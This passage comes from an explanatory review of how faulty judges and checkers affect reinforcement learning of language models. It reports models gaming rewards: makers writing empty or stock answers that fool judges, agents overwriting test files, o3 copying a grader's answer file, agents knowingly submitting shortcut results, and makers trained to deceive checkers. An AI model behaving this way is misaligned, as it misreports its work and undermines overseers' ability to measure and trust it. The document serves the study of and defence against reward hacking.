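A common convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

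f ≈ 3/n

If a judge handles n probes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such probes is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 probes the limit is 1%, and the exact calculation gives nearly the same figure. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 probes without a failure.

The rule is slightly too pessimistic for very small samples, but the conclusion still holds. Dev and colleagues used only 10 examples in most of their tests, to limit cost and leave time for manual review. A judge that got all 10 right could still be wrong about 26% of the time. On the 16 records with planted violations, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and each of the other three judges caught 14, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

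The probes also have to be independent. Thirty questions, each paired with ten versions of an empty answer, make 300 requests. But if the judge treats all ten versions alike for each question, the requests count as only 30 probes, and the limit is 10%.

A false-accept rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most purposes. If a company has a judge review 500 reports a year and 50 of them are wrong, it can expect one false accept every 20 years. Training requires far more verdicts. A run with 1,000 steps and 2,000 outputs per step produces two million outputs. If half of them are wrong, a judge with a 0.1% false-accept rate will reward about 1,000 wrong outputs, or one per step on average. At a rate of 1%, which 300 probes without a false accept can't rule out, it will reward about 10,000.

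This calculation assumes that the maker's wrong outputs fool the judge as often as the probes do, and that the rate stays constant. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long. The maker can learn little from the 1,000 false accepts if they have nothing in common, but if they share a feature that the maker can reproduce, the errors are exploitable and training will produce more of them at every step.

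### Judges of reasoning steps

Some judges, called process reward models, score each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. In principle they should be harder to fool, since a maker can't earn a good score with a lucky guess. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of a judge from Skywork and one judge from the Qwen family. All three give scores between 0 and 1. The Skywork judges estimate how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the score after the last step. The Qwen judge looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score of any step.

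The test began with matched pairs built from existing solutions. Some changes, such as rephrasing a step or making it longer, should not have affected the score. Others should have lowered it sharply, such as changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution, or inserting a false assumption. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger judges.

| Change to the solution or question | Qwen | Skywork |
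|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both judges ignored harmless changes, as they should. Skywork hardly reacted to false assumptions, and neither judge lowered its score much, on average, for a solution to a completely different problem. (In the text of the paper, Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions and Qwen mostly doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.)

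The pairs with false assumptions may exaggerate the fault. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the changes. People reviewed only the pairs in which the score moved by more than 0.5. If an inserted assumption was harmless, the score would rightly have stayed the same, and no person would have looked at the pair. In one of the paper's own examples, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, which doesn't necessarily invalidate the calculation that follows.

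The researchers also ran an automatic search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. It worked very well on the small Skywork judge, slightly on the larger one and not at all on Qwen.

Finally, two of the judges served as the only source of reward in training. The maker was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems came from the 2024 AIME. With the small Skywork judge, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of problems the maker solved never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen judge, which had resisted the automatic search, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The maker had learned to write one friendly opening sentence and no mathematics, which went unpenalised because the Qwen judge only penalises wrong steps.

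Tiwari and colleagues then asked what the maker had learned from the Skywork judge. On problems from the 2025 AIME, its solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after it. The researchers rephrased the trained maker's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

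So 43% of the gain in reward depended on the wording. The paper calls the other 57% the content component, but that label doesn't mean the mathematics improved, since the maker still got almost every training problem wrong.

The rephrasing result also shows a limit of matched pairs. When the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores barely moved, and a developer would have concluded that style didn't affect the Skywork judges' scores. But when solutions from a maker trained against such a judge were rephrased, their scores fell by 0.169. The comparison is imperfect because the larger Skywork judge scored the ordinary solutions and the smaller one scored the trained maker's. Still, the maker had probably learned particular phrases that raised the judge's scores and that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

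The training experiment was also an extreme case, because competition problems are far too hard for a maker of this size and it could earn almost no reward by solving them. A stronger maker on easier problems would have had more right answers to learn from, and might have taken longer to find the fault or never found it.

### Are built probes realistic?

One objection to adversarial testing is that nobody submits a punctuation mark as the answer to a mathematics problem. If a judge only has to score honest attempts by a known model, failing such a probe may never matter, and a developer who rejects the judge for it could choose one that is worse at the real task.

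In training, though, makers have repeatedly found such answers without help or any instruction to cheat. Zhao and colleagues took their first probes from their own maker's outputs. Huang and colleagues built probes from single symbols and meaningless text after both had appeared in a training run. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the maker collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs, mostly into giving empty answers. Makers produce many thousands of outputs during training. Some are bound to be short or malformed, and training reinforces any that earn a reward.

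Text aimed at the judge has become more plausible since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent days working on a test's scorer.

Makers don't learn to exploit every fault in a judge during training. Before fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' small judge accepted many of their probes, but their maker never exploited this weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges. Makers learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A judge's failure on a probe is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't predict that a particular run will collapse.

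A judge's failure matters more when the maker could easily produce the input that caused it. Models already leave answers blank, skip steps and confidently claim success, so a judge that accepts such responses shouldn't be used for training until it is fixed. The fix can be simple, such as a program that rejects any response without a final answer before the judge reads it. A long string of odd characters that only an automatic search could find is a much smaller concern, unless the outputs come from people or agents with a motive to run such a search.

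Probes can also miss faults that training exposes, as happened with the Qwen judge of reasoning steps. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend a trial training run before relying on a judge. The developer trains a maker against the judge for a few hundred steps, has an oracle mark a sample of the outputs during training, and stops if the judge's scores rise while the oracle's do not. The outputs that fooled the judge can then be added to the next set of probes. A clean trial is reassuring only for makers of similar strength and runs of similar length. In the run by Huang and colleagues, the two sets of scores did not diverge until about step 450.

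## What a checker's errors do to the model trained on them

Training compares a maker's outputs with one another and reinforces the ones the checker prefers, so it can expose a fault in the checker that every probe missed. This comparison is also why many of a checker's errors only slow the maker's learning, while a few ruin the maker.

### Group-relative training

Most of the training studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, or a close variant of it. Each step works as follows:

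1. The maker writes several outputs for the same problem, say eight.
2. The checker gives each output a reward, 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training software subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. This gives each output's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the maker's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage become less likely.

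If the checker accepts two of eight outputs, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted output has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each rejected one has about −0.6. If the checker accepts or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the maker learns nothing from that problem.

Nothing in these steps refers to the truth. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its false accepts.

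### Why random errors scale the signal by J

A checker's errors are random, in the sense used here, if they depend only on whether an output is right and not on anything else about it. As before, p is the share of the maker's outputs that are right, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the checker accepts. A right output then earns a on average, a wrong one earns b, and the average over the whole group is pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting this mean gives

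right outputs: a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b) = (1 − p)J

wrong outputs: b − [pa + (1 − p)b] = −p(a − b) = −pJ

With a perfect checker, J is 1 and the two results are 1 − p and −p. Random errors multiply both by J. For example, if a quarter of the outputs are right, a perfect checker puts right outputs 0.75 above the mean and wrong ones 0.25 below it. A checker that accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8, so these distances shrink to 0.60 and 0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation then changes them slightly further.

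Even a developer who knows J cannot restore the signal in GRPO by dividing every reward by it. Cai and colleagues explain that GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the spread, which cancels any correction that only shifts or rescales the rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the argument to a whole training run. In the simplest version, the maker's success rate on a problem changes at the rate

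η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The term p(1 − p) appears twice, once because training needs both right and wrong outputs to compare, and once because the maker's probabilities change slowly when they are close to 0 or 1. If the maker never solves a problem, p is zero and training can't help.

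Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards the level that a perfect checker would produce, but usually more slowly.
- If J is zero, accuracy drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, the maker gets steadily worse.

The title means that, above zero, errors change the maker's rate of learning but not its fate. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated a set of tests as the exact checker and flipped its verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives its average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 steps.

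| J | Random errors | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% false accepts, 10% false rejects | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% false rejects | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% false accepts | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% of each | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% false accepts, 50% false rejects | 0.16% |

The predicted direction is right in every row, but the predicted speed is not. A J of −0.1 should have produced a slow decline, yet the maker lost more accuracy than it gained with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues suggest that makers write longer responses as they get worse. The training software cuts these responses off and gives them no reward, which adds false rejects and lowers J further.

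The experiment also can't show that a noisy run eventually catches up, because all the noisy runs were still behind after 1,410 steps. Developers often add a penalty that stops the maker from drifting too far from the original model. In Rad and colleagues' own analysis, a run with this penalty settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a lower J leads to a lower final accuracy, however long the run.

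### Are false accepts worse at the same J?

Two rows of the table have the same J, 0.3, but opposite kinds of error. The maker finished 1.4 points lower with false accepts than with false rejects. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast mistakes disappear late in training, but their formulas imply that mistakes disappear faster when the checker makes only false accepts, which would favour the false-accept row.

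The standard deviation of the rewards is a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, a checker with 70% false rejects accepts only about 4% of outputs, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19. With 70% false accepts, it accepts about 74% of outputs, and the standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives a larger signal, so the formula predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with the false rejects. This assumes very large groups. In groups of eight the difference is much smaller because, with false rejects, most groups contain no accepted output. Once the maker solves more than half of the problems, the formula predicts that false rejects slow learning more than false accepts do.

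Rad and colleagues warn that false accepts are especially dangerous. That warning is sound for hard problems, but their experiment doesn't show that it holds for random errors in general.

A positive J doesn't guarantee that training will work either. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions, a J of 0.4. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, a J of 0.2, which was only 3.9 points below its score without errors. Errors can also hurt a model's performance on subjects it wasn't being trained on. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments with uncorrected errors, training on mathematics lowered a small Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

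### When one wrong output pays better than trying

The derivation treats all wrong outputs alike. Suppose instead that a checker accepts 80% of empty answers but only 10% of other wrong ones. It also rejects 14% of right answers, and the maker currently solves 10% of the problems.

An honest attempt earns, on average,

0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.176

An empty answer earns a reward of 0.80, more than four times as much. A right answer would earn slightly more, at 0.86, but the maker can't produce right answers at will. It can learn to leave every answer empty without learning any mathematics. Trying to solve the problems earns a higher average reward only if the maker already solves more than 92% of them.

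The table follows what happens as empty answers spread, assuming that the maker's skill on the remaining problems stays the same.

| Outputs left empty | Average reward | J over all outputs | Outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.76 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.75 | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 1% |

J stays above zero throughout, so a developer who relied on its sign would expect accuracy to rise while it fell by nine tenths. The reward curve would look excellent during this decline. An audit before training would hardly have helped, because a few empty answers barely change the overall error rates.

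A maker can exploit a false accept if it can produce the triggering output often enough for training to reinforce that output. Zhao and colleagues' maker exploited such an error and ended up writing little but a stock opening. The maker in Huang and colleagues' run also exploited one when its reward diverged from the oracle's. But both groups came across these errors by accident and couldn't compare them with other errors under the same conditions. That comparison requires a checker whose mistakes are all known.

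### Planting errors on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers like that. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and the researchers gave the checker one kind of error at a time. They trained two models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps of 64 problems, with four outputs per problem. The table gives the share of new problems each trained model solved on the first try.

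| Error added to the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
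| Accepts anything containing a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. The Qwen model trained with the programming term ended far below its starting score and 85 points below the same model trained with the exact checker.

Random errors did limited damage. With J at 0.5 in all four runs, false rejects harmed OLMo more than false accepts did, but harmed Qwen slightly less.

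The makers learned to avoid systematic false rejects. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, they stopped using that format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

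When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then leveled off. By about step 50 the checker accepted almost every output, so every advantage was close to zero and the makers had no useful training signal left.

The two trigger words led to very different results because of what the makers wrote around them. With the polite opening, the makers added the word and then did the sum as before, usually correctly. With the programming term, they began to write something like computer code and then a made-up result.

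### Which errors the maker finds

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have had under the exact checker. It is positive when these outputs tend to be better than the rest of their group and negative when they tend to be worse.

To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two phrases had almost the same negative conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of the maker's outputs before training, and its run ended with 2% of answers right. The second appeared in 5.9% of outputs, and its run ended with 89% right, about as good as training with no error. The maker wrote the second phrase too rarely to learn from it, and the exact part of the reward gradually removed it. Phrases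 with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare at the start.

A developer could estimate both numbers from a sample of outputs before training, but only for triggers that somebody has already thought of.

When the checker accepted outputs with the programming term only half the time, the makers never exploited the error and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy began to collapse before recovering after about 100 steps.

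Comparing average rewards wouldn't have predicted this, because honest attempts averaged less than 0.5 at the start. A likely explanation is that honest attempts soon earned higher rewards. Before training, Qwen could already solve 53.3% of the problems when its outputs were sampled less randomly, so it didn't need to learn much to average more than 0.5 honestly.

Overall error rates were a poor guide to these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer false accepts at the start, but the makers did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suspect that it pushed the makers towards consistently over- or underestimating.

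Gupta and Joshi describe evidence from a more realistic setting, in which the maker could overwrite the file that tested its work. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples from another model, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off. Wu and Tang, in another such study, found that makers tried to cheat, failed, gave up and later cheated successfully, most readily when honest work rarely earned rewards.

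### Occasional access to an oracle

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When the error had caused a plateau, using the exact checker once every 10 steps was enough to bring accuracy close to normal, with some delay. The same schedule only slowed the decline when the error had caused a collapse, and preventing the collapse required using the exact checker every second step.

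In most of these runs, the makers kept producing the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker accepted everything they wrote. Every advantage on that checker's steps was then zero, so all the learning came from the steps with the exact checker. A developer who used the exact checker for half of the training would need a good deal of the resources required to use it throughout, while the faulty checker would contribute almost nothing.

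The main results held up across three runs with different random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They held up less well for a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the harm from a checker's error can depend on the maker. The Qwen model never wrote the programming term, so the error involving that term had no effect. When the checker accepted near misses, the model's accuracy usually collapsed instead of levelling off.

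These were planted errors in sums, and most of them worked every time. Real checkers have messier faults, and researchers have reached quite different conclusions about those.

### Weak tests that did little harm

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are systematic. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) asked whether such errors harm the model being trained. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests to reward one copy and the extra tests to reward the other. Zhang repeated this with five seeds and evaluated all the models on other problems using the extra tests.

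The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Makers trained with those tests did only 0.20 points worse on the new problems, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Before training began, Zhang had decided to count any gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false accepts, cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% of the programs were actually wrong. The rest included programs that the extra tests had wrongly rejected. In about 12% of the groups with an accepted program, every accepted program was a false accept, so all the positive signal in those groups went to false accepts.

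False accepts made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late in training, no clear increase. The wrong programs seem to have shared nothing that the maker could learn to reproduce. On the problem where wrong programs persisted longest, all 55 of them were different. The untrained model made the same kinds of mistakes. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass three weak tests on one problem, but the same mistake doesn't help on the next problem.

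The result is weaker evidence of safety than the 0.20 figure suggests. Both copies improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems, so the checker's errors had little improvement to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points would still be about a quarter of the gain. On new problems whose original tests were weak, the makers trained with those tests did 1.6 points worse. Zhang chose this comparison after looking at the data, and the difference did not clearly recur in two other model families. Zhang describes the main result as a limit on the harm at this scale, not as proof that weak tests are harmless.

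### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that noisy training data clearly harmed models even without any trigger word or shortcut. Earlier studies had reported that models learned almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang re-examined one of these studies' data sets of supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% did not belong there, usually because the answer was right but written differently, or because the problem had more than one right answer.

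They removed those answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again, using a program that checked its answers against the remaining wrong references. The model scored 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than with correct references, depending on the benchmark. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Some test problems came from competitions published after the model's release, so memorised answers can't account for the whole difference.

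The wrong references were answers the same model had given before, so it earned a reward for repeating an old mistake and nothing for solving the problem. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct references, because it could reproduce its own mistakes more easily than right answers.

Gupta and Joshi class these as errors that the maker can't exploit, while Zhu and Kang say that the model easily exploits its existing flaws. Both descriptions are fair. No single phrase or format is rewarded on every problem, so the maker has no general trick to learn and doesn't collapse. But on each problem the checker rewards one particular wrong answer, which the maker already tends to give. These errors therefore also differ from random ones, which don't favour any one mistake.

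The result doesn't fit the theory of J very well. With a wrong reference, the program rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is below zero on every problem and accuracy should collapse. But with one attempt per problem, the trained model did slightly better than the untrained one. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so it may have learned little more than the format. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

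Reference answers that the model had no tendency to produce did much more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

Wrong references are also common in real data. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions with matching database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. A better comparison program would not have helped, because it would still have compared outputs with wrong answers.

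### Training on rubrics

A judge that uses a rubric can make every kind of error described above, and the rubric itself can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi summarise several studies of what happens when such a judge supplies the reward.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the maker exploited a weak judge more as training went on. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models on medical criteria for which the maker had newly earned credit. The share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% early in training to 65% later, by which point most of the apparent improvement came from the judge's mistakes.

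There was no such increase with a strong judge, but judges without a rubric still mostly preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge.

How much a flawed rubric harms the maker also depends on the type of flaw. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on an incomplete rubric lowered scores gradually, while training on a rubric with negated criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Gupta and Joshi compare this to the difference between a low but positive J and a negative J.

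In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, makers exploited six of the eight biases planted in judges. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit, in one case 478 steps. This is probably because a maker trying to do the task seldom happens to produce the features those judges favor, as with the rare phrases in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. A developer who ran only 100 steps could therefore have wrongly trusted a judge whose bias took 400 steps to appear.

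The same researchers had an auditing agent inspect the training runs without access to the judge. It flagged all six runs in which the maker had exploited a bias. This is encouraging, but six runs is a small sample, and planted biases may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Liu and colleagues' results are more troubling because they raise doubts about the oracle itself. They trained makers against judges of several sizes and used a stronger judge as the oracle to measure real quality. When the training judge did not reason before its verdict, the makers exploited it at every size. When it did reason, the makers learned to write outputs that fooled both judges, so the stronger judge's scores also rose, which would normally count as proof of success. One of these makers won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also relies on language-model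 judges.

A trial run that stops when the oracle's scores fall would not have caught this. Models often share weaknesses, and an oracle with the same weaknesses as the training judge is little use for detecting exploitation. People, or a program that measures an actual outcome, would make a better oracle than a larger language model, at least for a sample of the outputs.

### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

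Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. This is a serious limitation, because some Qwen models improve even when the reward carries no information. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so in theory the model should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with such rewards.

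Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. Another is that GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, and that these habits help with mathematics. Whatever the cause, a bad checker can look harmless if a developer tests it with this model on this benchmark. Training a second copy of the model on random rewards is a useful precaution, because a checker that does no better has contributed nothing.

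Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single seed or a single pairing of maker and judge. A single seed could easily have misled researchers in the experiment where 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, since anyone who ran it once would have had an even chance of calling the judge safe. For agents that work through long tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers but no studies of what happens to models trained on the checkers' verdicts.

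## Repairing a checker and training it against the maker

A developer who finds a maker exploiting its checker can correct the material the checker relies on, retrain the checker on its mistakes, or train the two against each other. Researchers have usually tried each repair on only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found no repair that worked against all three kinds of error (random, systematic and exploitable). Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each tested it on one task or a few models.

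### Correcting the answers, tests and examples

The only known remedy for wrong reference answers is to correct them. Cai and colleagues' method adjusts the training updates for the checker's false-reject rate, but Gupta and Joshi report that it failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when it used the true error rates. The method assumes that a checker's errors don't depend on the problem, but these references repeated the model's own mistake on each problem. Zhu and Kang tested both remedies in training.

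Weak tests are easier to repair because a developer can find the worst ones in advance. In Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, 16 sample outputs per problem were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those rewards. The maker probably gained little from this, since those rewards had hardly harmed it. For larger coding tasks, Gupta and Joshi report an offline repair in which software ran every proposed new test before accepting it. This fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

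Makers can also learn to cheat from the examples they are trained on before reinforcement learning, as some of Khalifa and colleagues' models did. Selecting those examples by whether the work was correct, rather than whether it passed the checker, removed the cheating learned this way.

### Hardening the environment

An agent that works in the same file system as its tests may be able to read or change them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models took such shortcuts in multi-step jobs, such as searching logs, training a small model and speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution. A program outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct result, and a separate rule-based check searched the record of each run for exploits.

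In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It came across the grader's answer file and copied the answers from it, which took two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to do the task honestly. The result was correct, but the run still counted as an exploit.

On the standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions, they ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. (Gupta and Joshi's range of 0% to 22.3% covers both sets of tasks.) The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. A model that doesn't cheat on easy tasks may therefore cheat on difficult ones.

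DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and early training, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. This suggests that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning made it more likely to cheat, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman then hardened the environment with four measures, first one at a time and then together.

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
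| Randomise file names or add codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Verify each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Remove files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Protect the scoring files and reject malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure had removed the same share of exploits in combination as it did alone, 1.3% would have remained. The measures therefore seem to block mostly different exploits. Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after it. (The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' average on standard tasks, about 4.6%, presumably because it also covers harder or longer tasks.)

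Thaman tested finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what a maker would learn from training in the hardened environment. The maker might find exploits that the rules for counting them don't cover. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models improve, unless designers keep updating it.

Removing a shortcut looks more reliable than asking an agent not to use it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often recognised that a shortcut was invalid and submitted the result anyway. The rates in the two benchmarks aren't comparable, however.

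### Retraining the judge on its failures

If the judge is at fault, a developer can collect the outputs that fooled it, label them correctly and retrain the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi describe one setting in which this prevented makers from collapsing during training, although a new search still found failures that got past the retrained judge. A test with only the old failures would have missed these new ones. After each retraining, a developer therefore has to search for new failures as thoroughly as before, and should expect to find some. Zhao and colleagues tested their retrained judge only offline, where it accepted almost no empty answers.

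In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the cycle over several rounds at OpenAI. They trained a maker on school mathematics problems with the checker's score as its only reward, and stopped when fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then trained a new checker on right and wrong solutions from every stage of the maker's decline, and began the next round. The maker generally needed more training before its accuracy collapsed against later checkers, but those checkers only sometimes became more resistant to other kinds of attack.

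Updating the checker along with the maker keeps its training up to date with the maker's outputs. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that this isn't enough if the two converge on a less visible form of reward hacking.

### A helpful maker and a deceptive one

In those rounds, the checker learned only from flaws that the maker happened to find. Researchers can also train a maker specifically to deceive the checker.

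Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game. The maker, or prover, always argues for the answer "yes", whether or not it is right. The checker, or verifier, is less capable but trusted, and it earns its reward by answering correctly. The maker therefore helps when the true answer is "yes" and deceives when it is "no", so the checker gains only from claims it can verify. A successful game ends with two properties:

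- Completeness: when the answer is "yes", some maker can always convince the checker.
- Soundness: when the answer is "no", no maker can.

Anil and colleagues proved that, if the players reach equilibrium, the game reliably has this outcome when the checker commits to a strategy before it sees the problem and before the maker chooses a strategy. If the maker commits first, the checker can learn to interpret whatever the maker sends, so the maker does best by sending nothing informative. If the checker sees the problem before committing, it can settle on the right answer for that problem and ignore the maker.

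The researchers tried the game on small images, each containing one red or blue plus sign. The checker had to name the colour but could examine only part of the image, and the maker told it where to look. After training, they froze the checker and optimised the maker's messages to fool it. At least 99% of the claims the checker accepted were still right. For a checker trained only with a fully cooperative maker, none of the claims it accepted under the same attack were right.

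Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models and the GSM8K word problems. One large model played both makers, depending on its instructions. Each round worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a new, much smaller checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original maker and the makers of earlier rounds.
2. They told the large model to be either helpful or deceptive, and it wrote solutions to a separate set of problems.
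3. The helpful maker earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the checker, and the deceptive maker for wrong ones that did.
4. The next checker's training data then included solutions by these makers, half of them right and half wrong.

In the version that worked best, any solution less convincing than average lost a point. Each of the others earned the amount by which the checker's score exceeded the average if its answer suited the maker's role, and lost that amount if it didn't. Another version applied the role test first and gave every unsuitable answer the same penalty. It worked less well, perhaps because the two makers soon wrote in different styles and the checker could recognise the style without finding the error.

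Over successive rounds, the deceptive maker needed more and more training to fool the checker. The researchers also measured legibility, meaning how easily people could tell whether a solution was right, by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the rounds went on, the contractors became more accurate on the helpful maker's solutions and less accurate on the deceptive maker's, though the researchers say their study of deceptive solutions may have been flawed. When the researchers instead trained a maker only to get the right answer, its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

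This legibility reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful maker's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the maker trained only on right answers.

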